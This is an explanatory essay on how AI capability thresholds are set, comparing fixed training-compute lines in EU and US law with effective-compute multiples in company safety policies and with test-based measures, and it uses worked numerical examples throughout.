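# Setting AI capability thresholds: fixed compute multiples versus response-based measures

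## What a capability threshold is and the two ways to set one

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system requires specified safeguards or restrictions. AI developers and governments set these levels in advance so that if a system can, for instance, guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the people responsible for it already know what they have to do. They worry because many of the abilities that make advanced AI useful are dual-use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as good. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop new medicines and might equally help terrorists develop new toxins.

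Thresholds differ in what they require when a system crosses them. The simplest bar the developer from taking the next big step, such as releasing the model, until certain protections are in place. Others require the developer to tell its board or a regulator, guard the model better against theft, or run more thorough tests. The strictest require a halt. The argument for setting these requirements in advance is that a company that has just finished an expensive model has strong reasons to conclude that the risk is acceptable, and a limit it wrote down earlier makes that conclusion harder to reach. Koessler and colleagues make this argument about limits on risk, but it applies equally to limits on capability.

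Some thresholds serve only as triggers. Crossing one obliges someone to test or report the system, without establishing whether it is dangerous. A trigger can be crude because crossing it leads only to further scrutiny.

Whoever sets a capability threshold has to define it with a number or a description, but ability has no natural unit. In practice, they can measure what went into the system, chiefly the computing power used to train it, or what the system does in tests.

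### Measuring what goes in

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the A100, an Nvidia chip. The chip's top speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

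For a language model there is a shortcut. Such a model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, the words and word fragments into which its developer cuts the training text. For every token, the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. So the total is roughly

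training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for AI developers for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would occupy about 17,000 A100 chips for four weeks at half their top speed.

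One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. The best-known legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so an error of this size matters only for models close to a threshold.

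It is harder to decide what counts as training. Developers begin with pre-training, a long run over a huge body of text, and then refine the model in shorter stages such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. For the largest models, the European Commission counts nearly all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes failed experiments and safety tests. The choice of definition hardly mattered when the later stages were tiny, but it matters more for a model like DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Erben and colleagues estimate that the later stages took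 about 20% of that model's compute budget.

People estimate a model's ability from its training compute, the number of operations used to train it, because of scaling laws. These describe an observed pattern in which a language model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) falls predictably as training compute grows. More compute makes it possible to train a model with more parameters on more text. Models with lower loss have in turn tended to do better at answering questions, writing programs and many other tasks. This pattern is empirical, and nothing guarantees that it will continue. According to Erben and colleagues, compute gives some idea of a model's average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any single one. This is a problem for a compute threshold because the abilities people worry about, such as breaking into computer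 networks, are specific.

The relationship between compute and ability also changes over time. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, and it improves as researchers find better methods and data. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is therefore more able now than one trained with the same amount a few years ago. Effective compute attempts to correct for this. Suppose that a baseline model (the earlier model used for comparison) took 10^25 FLOP, and that newer methods could match its performance with a quarter of that. If a developer uses the newer methods to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that model has twice the baseline's raw compute but eight times its effective compute, because each operation counts as four of the baseline's.

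How well the correction works depends on how "match its performance" is measured. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute based on loss is fairly smooth and easy to calculate, but tracks risk no better than raw compute does. Effective compute based on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is closer to real use but inherits the benchmark's faults. Effective compute therefore falls between the two approaches, because it counts operations but can't be calculated without first measuring what models do.

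### From operations to harm

Koessler and colleagues sort thresholds by how directly they relate to harm. A compute threshold, the least direct, is an amount of training compute. A capability threshold, in their narrower use of the term, is an ability of the model itself, such as being able to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold, the most direct, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

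Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Since the aim is to limit harm, it would seem natural to set risk thresholds for AI too, instead of relying on stand-ins.

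Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for AI with much confidence, because there is little history to go on and a general-purpose system can contribute to harm in many ways. Capability is easier to assess, but risk also depends on who can use the model, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society has prepared. For example, a model open to anyone poses a different risk from an equally capable one restricted to vetted users. A capability threshold that doesn't account for these factors can easily be too strict.

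Koessler and colleagues therefore use each kind of threshold for a different purpose. Compute thresholds serve as a first filter to pick out the models that need a closer look, and capability thresholds determine which protections a model needs. Risk estimates are mostly used to help set the capability thresholds. To do this, one chooses an acceptable level of risk, traces the ways a model could lead to harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. This division is sensible, though the last step depends on the same unreliable risk estimates that kept risk thresholds from having a more direct role. They acknowledge this, and want the estimates to inform the choice of capability level without dictating it.

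### Measuring what comes out

A response-based measure looks at what a system does when someone tests it, as a driving test does with a learner. A country could instead license drivers after, say, forty hours of lessons. Hours are easy to log, and a driving school could predict months ahead when a pupil would reach forty. But some pupils drive safely after twenty hours and others are still dangerous after sixty, and better teaching changes the number everyone needs. A test assesses the driving directly, but it needs an examiner, comes late, and covers only one route on one afternoon, so a pupil may pass without anyone learning how they drive on ice.

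The simplest such measure for an AI system is its success rate on a set of tasks. Another is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. A third is uplift, how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to people with the model and people with only, for example, an internet search engine, and comparing their results.

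Unlike a learner driver, who wants to pass the test, a developer facing a capability threshold may be better off if its model does badly. Even an honest tester can easily underrate a model, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result a great deal. Test results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, extra tools, fine-tuning and more time.

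Test results also have statistical uncertainty. Suppose a developer has promised to act if a model raises amateurs' success at some dangerous task by 15 percentage points, and a trial finds a rise of 10 points, with a plausible range from 2 to 18. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a developer can compare the threshold with either the average or the upper end of the range. Here the average is below the threshold, but the upper end is above it. They recommend running a larger trial when the range overlaps the threshold.

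They also recommend a safety margin, which is the gap between the score at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. If a model would be dangerous at the level of a human expert, the developer might act when the model is halfway there. The margin matters most for models whose parameters the developer plans to publish, because it cannot recall them afterwards.

### What a good threshold has to do

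A threshold can produce misses, which are dangerous systems below it, and false alarms, which are harmless systems above it. With any given measure, moving the threshold mostly trades one error for the other. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exclude the earlier model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be a miss if that model turned out to be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would include it, along with many other models that may be harmless. Reducing both errors together requires a measure that tracks danger more closely.

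The harm an error does depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If it triggers further testing, a false alarm leads to some paperwork and a round of tests, but if it forbids release, a false alarm could prevent a company from releasing its product. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that cruder measures should be paired with cheaper, more provisional obligations, and that expensive, final ones should wait for a better measure. Judging a threshold thus requires knowing its purpose as well as counting its misses and false alarms.

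The two kinds of threshold also differ in lead time, the time between when a system crosses the threshold and when the danger it is meant to signal arises. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, early enough to tighten security against theft during the run. Developers can run tests only once there is a model to test, though that may still be well before its release. An early signal is only as useful as the actions it allows, and someone who knows only that a large run is about to start can predict little about what the finished model will be able to do.

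The remaining criterion is how easily someone other than the developer can check the result, including what resources and access the check requires and how easily it can be gamed. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's designs. Confirming a test score may mean running the test again, which requires access to the model. A negative result is hard to confirm even with that access, because a model that failed a task might have succeeded with better elicitation.

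People who weigh these demands differently favour three kinds of threshold, although many would use more than one. Some favour fixed amounts of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or the 10^26 in an American executive order that the White House rescinded in January 2025. Others favour relative multiples, which tie the threshold to a baseline that moves. Raman and colleagues report that Anthropic once called for a full assessment of any model with four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested, and Erben and colleagues suggest a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A third group favours thresholds based on measured responses, which cover a system because of what it did in a test, regardless of how much compute it took to train.

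## The case for a fixed line in training compute

Supporters of a fixed compute line, a threshold stated as an absolute amount such as 10^26 FLOP, think training compute is the best measure now available for deciding which AI models to test for danger. Thorough tests take time and specialists, and most models are too weak to justify them, so a regulator needs a quick, inexpensive way to pick out the few that deserve a closer look. If the rules are to affect how a company trains a model, the regulator also has to identify that model before training begins.

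The fullest versions of the case are in the study by Heim and Koessler and in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. Most of the team behind the article works at the Institute for Law & AI. Heim co-wrote both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be. The position has had wider support, though, including from Microsoft, which Pistillo and colleagues cite as suggesting in 2023 that a compute threshold may be "the best option on offer today".

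### Why count operations

Training compute correlates with loss, and loss with ability. Heim and Koessler add a third correlation, between ability and risk. Misuse explains only part of that correlation. People also rely more on a model that works well, so its failures affect more people. Each of the three correlations is loose, and the overall one between compute and risk is looser still, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

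A compute line can work as a filter even if compute is only loosely related to risk among the models it catches, as long as the models it lets through are harmless. A high line lets nearly all models through. Pistillo and colleagues report that two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time they wrote. Only a few had passed 10^25 by mid-2024, so a line at that level gave regulators a very short list.

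Compute is also easy to count. The total is a single number that can be compared across hardware. Ability has many dimensions, and researchers can't agree on how to measure even one of them. Heim and Koessler name three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone. With a compute line, a company can work out for itself whether a rule applies. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so their records can be used to check what the developer reports. But Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has no standard method for measuring and reporting compute, so two honest companies could arrive at somewhat different totals.

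A compute threshold can also be applied before training starts. A large run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so a company estimates the compute before it commits the money, and a government can ask for notice of a planned run. The government could also ask for a forecast of the model's abilities, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable, citing how much forecasters disagree.

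A developer would also find a compute line hard to game. It might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark while keeping the ability behind the score. But if it shrinks a training run to stay below a compute line, the same methods will produce a weaker model. Methods do keep improving, so developers can reach the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress rather than evasion. Their reply answers the charge of gaming, but not the concern about what models below the line can do.

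Finally, a high line exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips for a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024, and for a 10^26 run at about $70 million. These estimates are low because they assume a cheap rental price and leave out staff and all computing beyond the main run. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that developing GPT-4 cost much more than $100 million. At any of these costs, a university laboratory won't cross the line by accident. This protection weakens as chips improve. The computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, and if that continued, a 10^26 run would cost roughly $35 million in 2026.

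### A first filter

Neither group says that a model above the line is dangerous. Heim and Koessler want the line to let the government see what companies are building and to make those companies put serious effort into understanding the risks. Tests then determine what protections a model needs. A regulator may demand a few straight away, such as guarding the model against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

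Regulators in other fields already use fixed thresholds to decide what to assess. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. Regulators use the user count to select platforms whose mistakes would affect many people, and rely on the assessment to find the mistakes, because a platform's size doesn't show whether it is harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly starts a full ecological assessment only when the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level.

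Heim and Koessler would also keep compute out of most AI law. A small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright as easily as a large one, so rules against those harms should apply whatever the size of the training run. Pistillo and colleagues, however, see uses for training compute even where no statute mentions it. A court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm could treat a very large training run as one sign that it should have.

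Even some critics accept compute thresholds as a way to screen models before closer scrutiny. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers them useful for this purpose, although he rejects the idea that training compute determines ability and argues that regulators pay too little attention to what happens when people run a model after training.

Treating the line as a filter keeps the burden of false alarms small. Misses are harder to correct, because nobody is obliged to apply the later, better measures to a model that falls below the line. One remedy is to set the line lower. Existing ways of improving a model after its main training run can add as much ability as five to twenty times more training compute would, and developers keep finding new ones. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest that regulators could leave a buffer of about tenfold for future improvements. But a lower line for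 general-purpose models would still miss specialised tools, such as those for designing biological molecules, which may be dangerous with far less compute. Both works concede this and look to other rules to cover such tools.

### A line as a ceiling

Some people want a compute line to stop development altogether. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Their plan combines chips with built-in limits, registries that track who holds the chips, identity checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas. They aim to make training above the limit technically infeasible as well as illegal. They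 acknowledge that parts of the plan, especially the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

They choose compute over tests for a different reason than Heim and Koessler do. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, so a reassuring result covers only those dangers. A compute ceiling doesn't depend on such a list because it blocks every model above a set amount of training compute, whatever danger the model would have posed.

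The choice of number matters much more for a ceiling than for a filter, however. Heim and Koessler can accept a somewhat badly placed filter because the models it catches are then tested and may be cleared. A badly placed ceiling could deprive the world of every benefit of the models it blocks, and because those models are never built, nobody could discover that they would have been harmless.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a number that regulatory proposals often cite, but they don't derive their own. They would have a panel of experts revise the ceiling regularly, guided by a broad set of ability tests. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best had needed, the panel would lower the ceiling. If new methods halved the compute required for that level, the ceiling would have to fall by about half to keep holding back the same abilities.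 So this proposal also relies on measuring what models do, and its supporters want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

Pistillo and colleagues cite two proposals from October 2023 for a much lower ceiling, which would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have taken. They consider a line that low unwarranted for now, because general-purpose models of that size have not posed extreme risks. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about when the danger arises. If a model could do serious harm during training, or before anyone had finished testing it, a filter that leads to testing would act too late, and a ceiling might be justified despite its drawbacks. If the danger comes mostly with release, a regulator loses little by letting the developer train the model and then testing it.

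### The lines in law

Legislators have so far chosen to filter models by a fixed line in training compute. The first such line in law came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act the following June. Among the American states that have since acted, California was first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), from the legal publisher Mondaq. Illinois had approved its own bill, SB 315, by the middle of 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of rules for frontier (most advanced) AI models by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

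| Law | Amount | What counts towards it | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning, generation of synthetic data and other work that adds to the model's abilities before release | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the European Commission, tests, steps to reduce risk, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force (Ansari, September 2026) |
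| US Executive Order 14110, general line | More than 10^26 operations | Computing power used to train the model | Reports to the government on planned and current training, security and test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological line | More than 10^23 operations | The same, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | The same | Rescinded January 2025 |
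| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | A public report with each new model and incident reports; large companies also publish a safety framework | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | A high line, going by CSIS's general account of US bills | Training compute | A published safety framework, risk assessment, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
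| Illinois SB 315 | A high line, on the same account | Training compute | A published safety framework, risk assessment, compulsory evaluation by a third party | Approved by mid-2026 |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That would be hard to establish case by case, so the Act presumes it of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will cross it. It can then try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If it succeeds, it can stop the special tests and drop any security measures it adopted as a precaution, as Heim and Koessler read the Act. The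 Commission can also place a model below the line in the same class, based on factors such as its training data and number of users, which lets the EU catch some of the models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

Order 14110 had milder consequences. It required companies to report the results of any tests for dangerous behaviour but not to run such tests, though a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. Its separate line for biology was a thousand times lower than the general one. Specialised biological tools take roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so the general line would not have covered them. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute line makes sense for such tools, because researchers have done little work on scaling laws in biology and data quality matters more there. The biological line also applied only to models trained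 "primarily" on biological data. Pistillo and colleagues cite an analysis that found a model below 10^26 could be trained on every known protein sequence and still escape that line, because biology would make up only a small part of its training data.

California's law uses training compute to decide which companies must set capability thresholds. A company counts as a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or starts a run intended to exceed that amount. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses the capabilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous. The company chooses the capability thresholds. In the bill's opening findings, the California Legislature concedes that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks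 in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

According to CSIS, American bills often combine a high compute threshold inspired by Order 14110 with conditions on cost or revenue. This general description doesn't establish the exact figure in New York's or Illinois's law. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, while Illinois made it compulsory.

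These laws can treat the same model very differently. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, roughly three times the estimate for GPT-4. If the developer offers it in the EU, the Act presumes systemic risk, since the total is six times the Act's threshold. Before President Trump revoked it, Order 14110 would not have covered the model unless the training data had been mainly biological, in which case the total would have been 600 times the order's threshold for such models. The model also falls below California's threshold, and below those of New York and Illinois if they follow the order's 10^26, as CSIS's description suggests.

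A model could cross California's line of 10^26 operations without another pre-training run. Suppose the developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and then 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. California counts both, which puts the model over the line at 1.1 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler would count only the 6 × 10^25 from pre-training. For this model to reach 10^26, the later stages would have to supply at least 40% of the total, about twice the share that Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1.

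### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The EU and American thresholds make sense only in comparison with the largest models of 2023. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year. The EU's threshold is about half of that and the American one about five times as much. No one had found that models become dangerous at either level.

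Heim and Koessler explain the gap between the EU and US thresholds as a difference in aim. In 2024 they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU set its line at the bottom of that range, which covered the leading models already in use, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The US government set its line at the top, to get notice of the next generation. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model that large. A regulator might reasonably choose the lower line if existing models already showed signs of dangerous abilities, and the higher one if they didn't. But the methods for testing this were very new. According to Heim and Koessler, the first paper on them had appeared only about a year before their own.

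People were considering other figures at the time. Jason Matheny of RAND, a research organisation, suggested 10^27 to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2023, and another group of scholars wanted a line slightly above GPT-4. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports suggesting that the EU's negotiators may have lowered their figure from above 10^26. People chose among round powers of ten based on how many existing models they wanted to include.

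A line chosen in this way goes out of date as the largest models grow. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run would go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. A threshold meant for models beyond the frontier then covers the frontier itself, and one meant for the frontier starts to include models well behind it. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, which Heim and Koessler think most likely means the most advanced at any given time. If they are right, the EU's figure has to move with the frontier, even though the Act states it as a fixed amount.

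## The case for multiples and fractions of a baseline

To keep a threshold up to date as models grow, lawmakers can set a number and tell a regulator to revise it, as both the EU and the Biden administration did. Or they can write a rule that changes the number automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Heim and Koessler describe both approaches and add that regulators should be able to correct even an automatic threshold as they learn which models are risky.

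From 2023 on, AI companies adopted rules that automatically trigger a new round of testing when the training compute of their newest model exceeds that of the last tested model by a set ratio. The argument for using a ratio comes from scaling laws. In their simplest form, loss falls by the same proportion every time compute grows by the same factor. Going from 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP should therefore improve a model about as much as going from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, even though the second step adds a hundred times as many operations. A company that tested at every fourfold increase would test once in each step, while one that tested after every additional 3 × 10^24 FLOP would test once in the first and a hundred times in the second.

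### The first company rules

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used a compute multiple to schedule tests. The company sorted models into safety levels and promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. To detect this in time, it would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without a large new run.

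A model can cross a dangerous level between two tests. Anthropic couldn't avoid this by testing constantly, since it trains models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time. It therefore aimed for a safety margin of 6x, designing its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger.

To see why the margin is larger than the interval, suppose that danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the alarm goes off at 100. In the worst case, a model passes its test at 99 units and is next tested at four times that, or 396 units. The alarm then goes off while the model is still a third below the danger level. If Anthropic tested only at every 6x, the next test would come at 594 units, just below the danger level.

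The gap between 396 and 600 units lets training continue while the testers work. If a model takes 60 days to reach 396 units on a constant number of chips, it will reach 600 about a month later. Anthropic later set itself a target of about a month for testing and deciding, which would just fit. On a faster run, the model would reach 600 before that month was over unless the company paused training.

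Another problem is that Anthropic stated its safety margin in effective compute, but its tests produced pass rates. For autonomous abilities, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the warning threshold was passing half the tasks. Anthropic chose 50% to create the margin. To check that a model at this threshold has one-sixth of the effective compute at the danger level, one would need to know how the pass rate rises with compute, and at the time the company had only five tasks, which it described as placeholders.

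OpenAI published its own rule three months after Anthropic. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed OpenAI to testing often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or its researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework added no numerical margin to the ratio, but frequent tests need a smaller margin because a model tested at every doubling can overshoot the alarm by a factor of only about two.

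Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The lab aimed to test its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design the tests to set off an alarm for any model within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. A margin of exactly 6x would cover the interval between tests but leave no time to run them.

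The laboratory estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the formula for training compute, which multiplies parameters by training tokens. A developer that increases both by the same factor needs about 2.4 (√6) times as many of each to use six times the compute.

| Policy | Interval in effective compute | Time limit for fine-tuning | Safety margin |
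|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | At least 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |

Anthropic explained why its margin exceeded its interval, but not why the interval should be 4x rather than 3x or 5x. It expected that more dangerous models might need testing at every 2x increase. The ratios probably reflect how often each company thought it could test thoroughly, since nobody had good evidence on how much a dangerous ability could grow over a given multiple.

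### How often a test falls due

Effective compute combines the operations a developer actually performs with the improvement in its methods:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since the baseline.

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the time until a multiple triggers a test is

months to trigger = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(yearly growth),

where ln is the natural logarithm and yearly growth is the factor by which effective compute rises in a year.

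If a company's physical compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. It would then reach a 4x trigger in 12 × ln 4 / ln 15, or about 6.1 months. The efficiency figure is disputed and is used here as an illustration.

| What grows | What the trigger counts | 2x | 4x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x a year, efficiency 3x | Effective compute | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
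| Compute 5x a year, efficiency 3x | Physical compute | 5.2 months | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| Compute flat, efficiency 3x a year | Effective compute | 7.6 months | 15.1 months | 19.6 months |
| Compute flat, efficiency 3x a year | Physical compute | Never | Never | Never |

The last two rows show why the companies chose effective compute. If a company ran out of chips or money and its training runs stopped growing, its models would still improve as its methods improved. A trigger that counted only physical operations would never fire, however good the models became. A trigger that counted effective compute would fire after about 15 months at a ratio of four.

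At these growth rates, the time limits would prompt most of the tests. Anthropic's three-month limit would require two rounds of testing before effective compute grew enough to reach the 4x trigger. Effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year to reach that trigger every three months.

But developers don't scale up smoothly. A developer may spend a year on small improvements and then start a run that ends at sixteen times its baseline. If the number of chips and the methods stay the same, that run passes the 4x mark a quarter of the way through, and the developer has to test the model then, whatever the date. A partly trained model can look weaker than it will be when finished, because developers leave much of the fine-tuning until the end. Anthropic therefore promised to do some fine-tuning before testing such a model.

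A multiple also depends heavily on its baseline, because it measures only the change from it. A start-up whose second model uses four times the compute of a tiny first one would have to run a full round of tests on a harmless system. A leading company whose last model was almost dangerous could triple its compute and not have to run any, which is why Anthropic paired its ratio with an early warning. A regulator who wanted to apply one multiple to everyone would have to pick a common baseline, which would amount to setting a fixed compute threshold until someone updated the baseline.

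### Where the efficiency figure comes from

A developer can count physical compute, but it has to infer the efficiency gain. One way is to train a series of models with the old methods, measure their loss, and plot a curve of loss against compute. The developer then trains a model with the new methods, measures its loss, and uses the curve to find how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same loss. That amount is the new model's effective compute, and dividing it by the physical compute gives the efficiency gain. The developer therefore derives the efficiency gain from measured performance, even though it is an input to the formula for effective compute.

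Small errors in the loss make a large difference. Suppose that, with the old methods, loss falls in proportion to compute^(−0.05), a simplified curve of roughly the shape that researchers find for language models. Then

effective multiple = (old loss / new loss)^20.

If the baseline model has a loss of 2.00 and the new one a loss of 1.866, the multiple is 4.0 and the trigger fires. If the developer measured the new loss 1% too high, at 1.885, it would calculate a multiple of about 3.3 and carry on without a full test.

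The choice of test matters even more. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic tracked effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) instead defined it by performance on relevant tasks, and the company planned to combine weighted results from several datasets in areas such as coding and science.

Suppose a new model's improvement in coding matches what an eightfold increase in compute would produce, but its improvement in biology matches only a twofold increase. With equal weights, the geometric average is a multiple of 4, which is high enough to require a full assessment. If biology counts for three-quarters of the total, the multiple falls to about 2.8, and the company can skip the assessment. Neither weighting is wrong, but a company worried about cyberattacks would have good reason to prefer equal weights, which give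 coding more influence.

A multiple of effective compute is thus partly a response-based measure, and it loses some of the advantages of a raw count of operations. To check an efficiency gain, an outsider needs access to the model and has to agree with the developer on the test.

Heim and Koessler therefore recommend effective compute to companies, which have the necessary data, but advise regulators against using it for now. They also worry that publishing the figures would reveal a company's technical progress to its competitors. They still consider the idea promising, and suggest that a standard collection of benchmarks might one day make effective compute something like GDP per capita for AI performance.

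Even companies can't capture every capability gain in the ratio. In 2025 Anthropic had no measure that combined gains from fine-tuning and better prompts with growth from pre-training, so it counted those gains in months and required a new assessment once six months' worth had accumulated.

### From ratios to the calendar

By 2025 Anthropic was also using the 4x ratio to help decide which models needed no further testing. The company first ran automated tests to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a full assessment. A model met that description if it had at least four times the effective compute of the earlier one or if the six months had passed. Otherwise it needed no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for it.

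Comparing each model with the last one fully assessed ensures that a series of small increases eventually triggers a new assessment. If every new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third has about 3.4 times the baseline's and the fourth about 5.1 times, so the fourth passes the 4x threshold and needs an assessment. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, none of them would reach 4x.

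Anthropic also used the ratio to control training. If a model fell just short of a capability threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the next safeguards were ready. If a model crossed a threshold and needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would pause training any other model that reached the same effective compute (a multiple of one) until that protection was in place.

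Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), schedules public risk reports every three to six months rather than by a compute ratio. Between reports, the company promises to analyse any publicly deployed model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically in either case, so Anthropic has to judge whether to publish between scheduled reports.

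Anthropic explains the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development. That is a reason not to promise to pause alone, but it does little to explain why the company stopped using a 4x ratio to schedule its assessments. The difficulty of measuring effective compute seems a more likely reason. In 2025 Anthropic had already called effective compute a fairly new concept, described its measurement as an open research question, and said it might adopt another metric.

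The new policy still uses effective compute to describe how fast AI is improving. One of its capability thresholds concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if the pace of progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. In the company's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At double the pace, two years' progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

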